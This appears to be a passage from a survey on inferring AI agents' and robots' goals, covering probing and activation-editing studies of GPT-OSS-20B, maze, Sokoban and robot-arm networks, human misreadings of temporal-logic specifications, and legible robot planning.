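The best reply is that the score is relative, but observers who agree on the outcomes and the candidate goals will get the same score, just as people who agree on a reference frame will measure the same speed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly replies that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. It also concedes that a high score shows only that the behaviour fits some objective, not which objective is the agent's.

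The black hole is then less of a problem, because the mouse's moves don't affect the outcome. They therefore provide no evidence about it, and a score of zero is right. The level of detail matters more, because no measurement can show that "cheese" is the one correct description. But an observer can test whether "food" is too broad by offering the mouse both cheese and bread.

Some evidence also suggests that the score reflects a property of the agent. Everitt and colleagues found that their models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and on a separate test of how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. This consistency would be surprising if the scores came mainly from how the researchers had described each task.

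Two descriptions of an agent may predict the same behaviour but different effects from changing a particular activation, so looking inside the agent gives another way to test them. The classifier's failure doesn't rule out this kind of test, because the classifier examined weights, whereas most studies examine activations while the network responds to a known scene.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, treats a precise definition of an AI system's goals and beliefs as an open problem. Without one, an engineer can still find out whether a robot follows chargers or green signs, even if neither description is the only correct one.

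### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with a search for beliefs and plans in the agent's activations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. It received a grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and its own position, and chose one move at a time.

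The grids ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15, and from no internal walls to a full maze. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. In the densest mazes, 67% of its moves were optimal. These figures alone don't show whether the model pursued the goal less consistently on harder grids or was worse at finding the way.

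The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal, all of which left the difficulty unchanged. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This counts against explanations such as "usually go up and right", which would work on some grids but fail on their rotated versions.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time.

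Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data that keys usually help in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door. Either way, "reach the goal by the shortest route" does not fully describe what guided the model.

### Reading a map from the activations

To find out what the model encoded about each grid, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activations. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model started reasoning. Each probe received these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The researchers repeated this for every square to produce a map of the grid.

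A non-linear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations. The decoded maps usually included the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they often marked neighbouring squares as well and missed many walls. Even on the largest grids, the most probable position for the agent or the goal was less than two squares from the true one on average.

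The information changed as the model reasoned. The accuracy of the map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% afterwards. Another decoder predicted the model's next moves, and its accuracy on the first move rose from 42% to 66%. Before reasoning, this decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7% of the time. Independent random guesses would do so 0.1% of the time, although always guessing that the model would keep going straight would probably be right more often.

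A non-linear probe's success is weaker evidence than a linear probe's, because the probe may compute part of the result itself. The grid was in the prompt, so the activations could contain scattered information about it that the probe learned to assemble into a map, even if the model never does.

### Mistakes that are right on the decoded map

The researchers next calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the decoded map.

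Suppose the goal is to the right, but the decoded map shows it to the left, and the model goes left. The model may be trying to reach the goal but be mistaken about the goal's location, like the robot that walks to an empty charger because its map is out of date. Here, though, the decoded map gives the observer some direct evidence of the mistake.

But the model's moves matched the true grid better than the decoded map, at about 87% on average. The published figures make it possible to work out roughly how the moves divide up:

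| Grid size | Right on both | Right only on the true grid | Right only on the decoded map | Wrong on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-by-7 | 89% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 15-by-15 | 66% | 13% | 13% | 8% |

On small grids, when a move was right on either the true grid or the grid decoded by the probe, but not both, it was usually right on the true grid. The model must therefore have used information that the probe missed. On large grids, moves were right about equally often on each.

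Some of the 57.9% could also be coincidence. There are only four moves, and two of them are often optimal, so a wrong move has a fair chance of being optimal on any inaccurate map. Testing the same moves against maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how often this happens.

Arghal and colleagues also counted a move as right if it was optimal for any of up to ten likely positions of the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then explained more moves than the true grid did. The team interprets this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty. But this is weak evidence, because allowing more positions makes it easier for any move to count as right.

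### When changing the activations changes nothing

Information that can be decoded from a network's activations doesn't necessarily affect the agent's behaviour. For example, someone might be able to decode the time of day from a robot's activations because the camera image gets darker in the evening, even if the robot drives the same way at noon and at night.

To test whether the decoded positions guided the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They copied activations from one grid into the model's run on the other. If the model used the position encoded in these activations to choose its move, the move should have changed. They tried three layers separately, at several places in the text, including those where they had trained the probes. The move didn't change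 in any of the 456 tests.

When the researchers copied the activations at every layer at once, the move always changed. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid text is close to giving the model a different grid, so the result reveals little about where or how the model stores the goal. They conclude that the information is spread across layers, which would explain why a probe can read it at one layer while an edit there has no effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the decoded map guides the model's moves.

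The experiments also differ from a robot's usual working conditions, because the agent could see the whole grid and a robot rarely sees all of its surroundings. The researchers tried hiding parts of the grid, but GPT-OSS-20B and even the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking kept backtracking needlessly, so the researchers left that version for later work.

### Edits that redirect an agent

Similar edits have worked on smaller networks. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

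The researchers used three distances, including the straight-line distance to the cheese, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. They were right in 82% of mazes, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. For paths of the same length, the network was more likely to reach cheese that was closer in a straight line. They conclude that the network has more than one goal and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

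The researchers found 11 channels about halfway through the network that were active where the cheese was. Each channel is a small grid of activations, and raising a single activation in one of the 11 often made the agent go to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well far from the agent's usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese also had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

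This is good evidence that the network heads for whatever it registers as cheese, which is hard to establish from its routes alone. But the edit probably gives the network something more like a false belief than a new goal, because the network then acts as if the cheese were somewhere else. An edit that made the network seek a different object would be better evidence of a separate, changeable goal.

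Researchers have edited plans in other networks. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. Linear probes on the network's activations could predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes trained on the picture of the board did much worse, so the network had computed most of this information itself.

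The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the agent's activations to represent "never" on the squares of the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table compares the results with those of the other experiments.

| Network | Edit | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copy one layer from a grid with the agent or goal moved | Move changed in 0% of tests | 100% when copying every layer |
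| Maze | Copy the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere | Most likely move changed in 40% of mazes | 11% with the cheese in the same place |
| Sokoban | Change the agent's planned route at the last layer | Took the long route in 98.8% of levels | 27.8% with random edits |
| Sokoban | Change a box's planned route at the last layer | Took the long route in 80.6% of levels | 4.1% with random edits |

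Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level. Successful edits changed the agent's route but not the result, as one would expect if the route served the goal of getting boxes onto targets. A network that had only memorised moves would probably have failed after such a change.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows how a similar network builds its plans. Individual channels represent moves in a particular direction, so they can be read without a probe. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they join. If a path runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps. Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 cut it by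 41.3%, while doing it to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%.

The paths that start from the targets are the closest these studies come to showing a goal at work, because they show the network planning backward from where the boxes should end up. They were easier to find than they would be in most networks, because the activations of both the maze network and the Sokoban networks are laid out like the board, with specific positions corresponding to specific squares. A language model has no such layout, which may be one reason edits at a single layer failed.

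### Robot arms that return to a place

Many recent robot arms use *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, describe such an arm that put a can of soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket 5 cm, the arm missed it. As with CoinRun, this raises the question of whether the network had learned to reach an object or a place.

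*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a method for reading features from these networks with a linear probe and shifting them with small edits. But Grant and colleagues argue that editing one feature can't show whether a network represents an object or the object's usual position, because the two went together in training and the features reflect both. They recorded a network's activations during one task and inserted them while the network processed a different scene and instruction. The arm should have reached for the cup in the new scene if the activations encoded "pick up the cup", or repeated its old path if they encoded "go to this position".

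With the model π0.5, the simulated arm followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 runs. The figure was 52% with SmolVLA and 57% with GR00T N1.5, two other models. The measure compares the arm's movements with those of the two tasks, so a result near 50% means that the arm didn't clearly follow one task more often than the other.

On a real UR10e arm, the researchers also moved the object by 10 to 15 cm and then inserted activations from an earlier run. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the object's old position, where it picked up the wrong block if there was one and otherwise closed on empty air.

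The study also shows that a network can represent a fact but barely use it. Linear probes could recover the instruction from the activations of every model that received one. Yet on one set of tasks, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time without an instruction and 99% with one, because the scene showed what to do. On another set, where the scene left the task unclear, removing the instruction reduced its success from 99% to 12%. An observer who found the instruction in the activations during the first set might wrongly conclude that the robot was following it.

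The 99.6% result from inserting activations is weaker evidence than it appears. In the main test, Grant and colleagues replaced the activations in two layers of the part of the network that generates movements. By then, the network may already have located the object and turned its position into a path. If so, inserting the old activations would replay the old path even if the network normally uses the object's location. The moved-basket test doesn't have this problem because the researchers changed only the scene.

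## Whether people can understand and check an inferred specification

A specification may come from recorded runs, new tests or a robot's network, but it explains the robot only to someone who can tell what it allows and forbids. With a temporal-logic formula, this can involve three different tasks:

- Reading the formula, or putting it into words.
- Matching it to a run, or deciding whether that run satisfies it.
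- Predicting the robot in a new scene, which requires thinking about every run the formula allows there.

Someone may correctly read ◇charger ∧ □¬lava as "reach a charger and never touch lava" and still not realise that it allows the robot to recharge while wet. Predicting exactly which run the robot will choose requires a model of its behaviour as well as the specification.

### Two common misreadings

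In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied mistakes in LTL over two years. They used a first round with 90 students to find questions that exposed misunderstandings, then tested 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. The 57 students got 23% of answers wrong when translating formulas into English and 47% wrong when writing formulas from English descriptions. The researchers got 15% and 28% wrong, and the students who reasoned aloud got 24% and 47% wrong.

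In a typical error with "until", many people would read ¬charger U dryer only as a ban on recharging before the robot reaches the drying tile, and forget that the robot must also reach that tile eventually. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 made this kind of mistake, as did two of the researchers.

The other error is to read a formula as if it began with "always" (□) when it doesn't. Without □, water → (¬charger U dryer) is evaluated only at the first step of a run. If the robot starts on a plain tile, it satisfies the formula even if it later drives through water and straight to the charger. A reader who takes "if" to mean "whenever" would mistake this weak condition for a safety rule covering the whole run. People also often left out "always" when writing formulas.

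A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected five more sets of answers over three years. The table shows the share of wrong answers. The groups answered different sets of questions, so comparing tasks is more informative than comparing groups.

| Group | Matching a run | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
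|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |
| Students of automated planning, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of automated planning, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers from a temporal-logic symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |

Matching was the easiest of the three tasks for every group, and writing was the hardest. An observer whose software infers the formula doesn't have to write that formula, but may still have to write one to state what the robot was supposed to do.

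Teaching could reduce these errors. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tutor based on the misconceptions, such as the belief that in "x until y", x must become false when y becomes true.

### Judging every plan a formula allows

Researchers often say that formulas are easier for people to interpret than neural networks. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence in 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. Only three cited relevant social science, and none tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

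Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with *signal temporal logic* (STL), which adds numerical measurements and time limits to LTL. For example, F[0,30] charger means "reach the charger within 30 steps". Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a grid-world game of capture the flag, each with a specification that restricted the blue team's plans. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether blue would win with every plan the specification allowed, whether blue could lose with one of them, or whether no plan could satisfy the specification. This task resembles the prediction task because participants had to think about all the allowed plans.

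On average, they were right 45% of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering that the specification guaranteed a win would give about 50%, since half of the specifications did.

Most of the participants' answers were right when the specification guaranteed a win, but most were wrong when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped. Overlooking possible losses is a serious problem for inferred specifications, which can easily be too permissive. For example, a reader of ◇charger who imagines the robot going around the lava may not notice that the formula also allows it to drive through.

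Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the symbols weren't the only source of difficulty. (Correct hints in English did help the formula-learning software described earlier, but that software could check every candidate.) Longer specifications weren't significantly harder either, though all of them were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

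Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher, with a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. But they were very confident, and about as confident when wrong as when right. The other participants were less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful. An engineer therefore can't tell from a colleague's confidence whether the colleague has understood an explanation of a robot.

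The task was new to all the participants, and mistakes had few consequences for them. People who work with one robot for months might do better. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing example runs beside the formula, or asking people to choose between several specifications instead of approving one.

### Making people show examples

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a later study from the same laboratory, tested whether people do better if they have to construct examples. Each of the 55 participants received ten specifications for a simpler game, in which blue had to reach a target within 30 steps without getting too close to red. They only had to say whether blue would always win.

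Two of the three groups had to draw routes that satisfied the specification before answering. They needed three winning routes to say that blue would always win, or one losing route to say that blue could lose. One of these groups also got feedback when a route broke the specification.

Accuracy was 67% with routes and feedback, 66% with routes alone and 62% with neither, and the differences were not significant. The overall average was 65%, which is 15 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. The average in the earlier study was 45%, which was 12 points above guessing. The later study also used longer specifications, with 43 to 97 symbols.

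The comparison included only about 45 people, so it could have missed a small benefit. Hurley and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if someone in the feedback group gave up on drawing a route, which may have lowered that group's score. A more basic weakness of the method is that three winning routes don't rule out a losing one.

A computer could search for a losing route instead, but only if someone had already defined a loss precisely. This is easy in a game but harder for an aim such as "watch out for nearby cyclists", which Hurley and colleagues give as an example of what people want from real robots.

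### Splitting a formula into levels

Some evidence suggests that a better layout makes formulas easier to read. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, split a long formula into levels. Suppose robots must deliver item a, and then items b and c in either order. An ordinary formula for this is:

◇(pick a ∧ ◇(place a ∧ ◇(pick b ∧ ◇place b) ∧ ◇(pick c ∧ ◇place c)))

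The hierarchical version has a short formula for the order of the deliveries and another for each delivery:

- Whole task: ◇(A ∧ ◇B ∧ ◇C)
- A: ◇(pick a ∧ ◇place a)
- B: ◇(pick b ∧ ◇place b)
- C: ◇(pick c ∧ ◇place c)

Luo and Liu recruited 25 people online, all with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and excluded those who answered few questions correctly, which left 20. Each person saw four ordinary and four hierarchical specifications for sorting blocks, and chose which of four English descriptions matched each one. They were right 86.3% of the time with the hierarchical versions and 65.0% with the ordinary ones. They also answered faster with the hierarchical versions, taking 47.1 seconds on average compared with 78.3. In separate questions, they chose the hierarchical version as clearer 72.9% of the time.

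The accuracy figures probably overstate how well people in general would do, because Luo and Liu used the same questions to exclude participants and to measure accuracy. The two versions of each task were also not logically equivalent. In one pair from the preference questions, the ordinary formula forbids the robot from picking up the diamond before it has placed the circle, while the hierarchical version allows this as long as the robot finishes with the circle first. The hierarchical version may therefore look simpler partly because it requires less.

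The layout also creates a new way to misread a formula. A reader who replaces A, B and C with their definitions, expecting to recover the ordinary formula, gets one that is true whatever order the deliveries happen in, which loses the requirement to deliver item a first. Luo and Liu define separate rules for tracking when each part is complete. Their study tested whether people could recognise a description of a task, and someone who can do that may still miss a dangerous plan that the specification allows.

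### What people see in a learning agent

People can also infer goals directly from a robot's behaviour. In the maze experiments, their judgements closely matched the results of inverse planning. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studied what people infer when an agent is still learning and often acts badly.

In their first study, nine people watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. One inference was that it wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety. The character had to avoid the holes to reach the exit, so avoiding them could look like a separate goal.

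In the second study, 34 people watched two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training. One had to clean up dirt and find the exit without breaking furniture, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table. The goals that people named fell into four groups:

- **Outcomes**, such as finding the dirt or moving the box to the target.
- **Ways of doing the task**, such as working quickly, accurately or safely.
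- **Learning about the surroundings**, such as mapping the room or finding out how far the arm could reach.
- **No goal.** One person doubted that the robot had "any idea of a goal in mind".

Early on, people often said that the robot wanted to learn about its surroundings, but they almost never said this by the last clips. The robot's reward stayed the same throughout. It explored early on because of the way it was learning, and observers interpreted that exploration as a goal.

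Those who saw no goal had read a description of the robot's objectives and rewards before watching, so they knew what it was supposed to do. They may have been right about its behaviour, because an agent that has barely started learning may move almost at random. The goal-directedness score described earlier would then also be close to zero. An engineer might say that the robot's reward has been its goal from the start, while an observer might reasonably say that the robot isn't pursuing a goal yet.

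The descriptions make the other answers harder to interpret, because people may have repeated the objectives they had read instead of inferring them from the video. Hilpert and colleagues also asked directly what goals the robot had, which may have encouraged people to name one. They sorted the answers into groups but did not score their accuracy, so the study shows what kinds of goals people attribute to a robot but not how often they are right.

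### Robots that make their goals obvious

In *legible planning*, a robot chooses actions that make its goal easier to infer, even if they cost more. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, describe a method that works in three steps:

1. Use a planner to generate many plans that reach the robot's goal.
2. After each step of each plan, estimate how probable an observer would think each possible goal is.
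3. Choose the plan that makes the true goal clearest on average, with a penalty for long plans.

The second step uses inverse planning. For each goal, the robot divides the cost of the lowest-cost plan by the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the actions so far. This ratio, R, is 1 if the actions fit an optimal plan and lower if they waste effort. If the goals start out equally likely, the method assumes the observer gives each one a probability proportional to exp(R/τ). A smaller τ makes the observer more sensitive to wasted effort.

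Suppose a robot is going to charger A, on the left, but an observer thinks it could also be going to charger B, on the right. Both are ten moves away along the same corridor. While the robot is in the corridor, R is 1 for both goals, so the observer gives each a probability of 50%. The robot could instead turn into an aisle on the left. The whole trip would then take 12 moves to A or 16 to B, so R is 10/12 for A and 10/16 for B. With τ = 0.1, the observer now gives A a probability of 89%. The robot makes two extra moves to make its goal clearer.

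Persiani and Hellström give the example of a robot searching for people in a dangerous building while a commander outside follows its position on a map. The most efficient route to the robot's destination would leave the commander less sure which room it is heading for. The robot therefore takes a less efficient route over some obstacles, which keeps it away from the other rooms as much as possible. The commander's map doesn't show the obstacles, so the robot uses a map without them to estimate what the commander will infer.

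In tests on nine types of planning problem, with no penalty for length and 200 plans to choose from, the method chose plans that were on average 1.54 times as legible as the lowest-cost ones, by its own measure, but 2.09 times as long. In one set of block-stacking tests, they were more than six times as long. With a small length penalty, the chosen plans were 1.16 times as legible and 1.36 times as long.

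The observer in these tests was the same model that the robot used to choose its plan, so the results don't show whether people would find the plans clearer. Persiani and Hellström leave that question to future work, but they cite earlier experiments by Dragan and colleagues in which people found a robot arm's motion easier to interpret, and worked with the arm more smoothly, when it moved legibly.

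Legible behaviour can mislead an observer who assumes that the robot minimises cost. Suppose the robot turns into the aisle only to show where it is going, and the observer considers two tasks, "recharge at A" and "inspect the aisle, then recharge at A". Under the cost-difference formula with β = 1, the turn has a probability of 0.12 for the first task, because it wastes two moves, and 1 for the second. The observer would favour the inspection task by about 8 to 1 after one run, and by nearly 600 to 1 after three such runs treated as independent evidence.

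The observer can test for this by removing charger B and making sure the robot knows it is gone. A robot that was using the aisle to signal its goal should then take the corridor, provided it thinks an observer would now consider only A as a destination, because it no longer needs to signal. A robot that has to inspect the aisle will still go that way.
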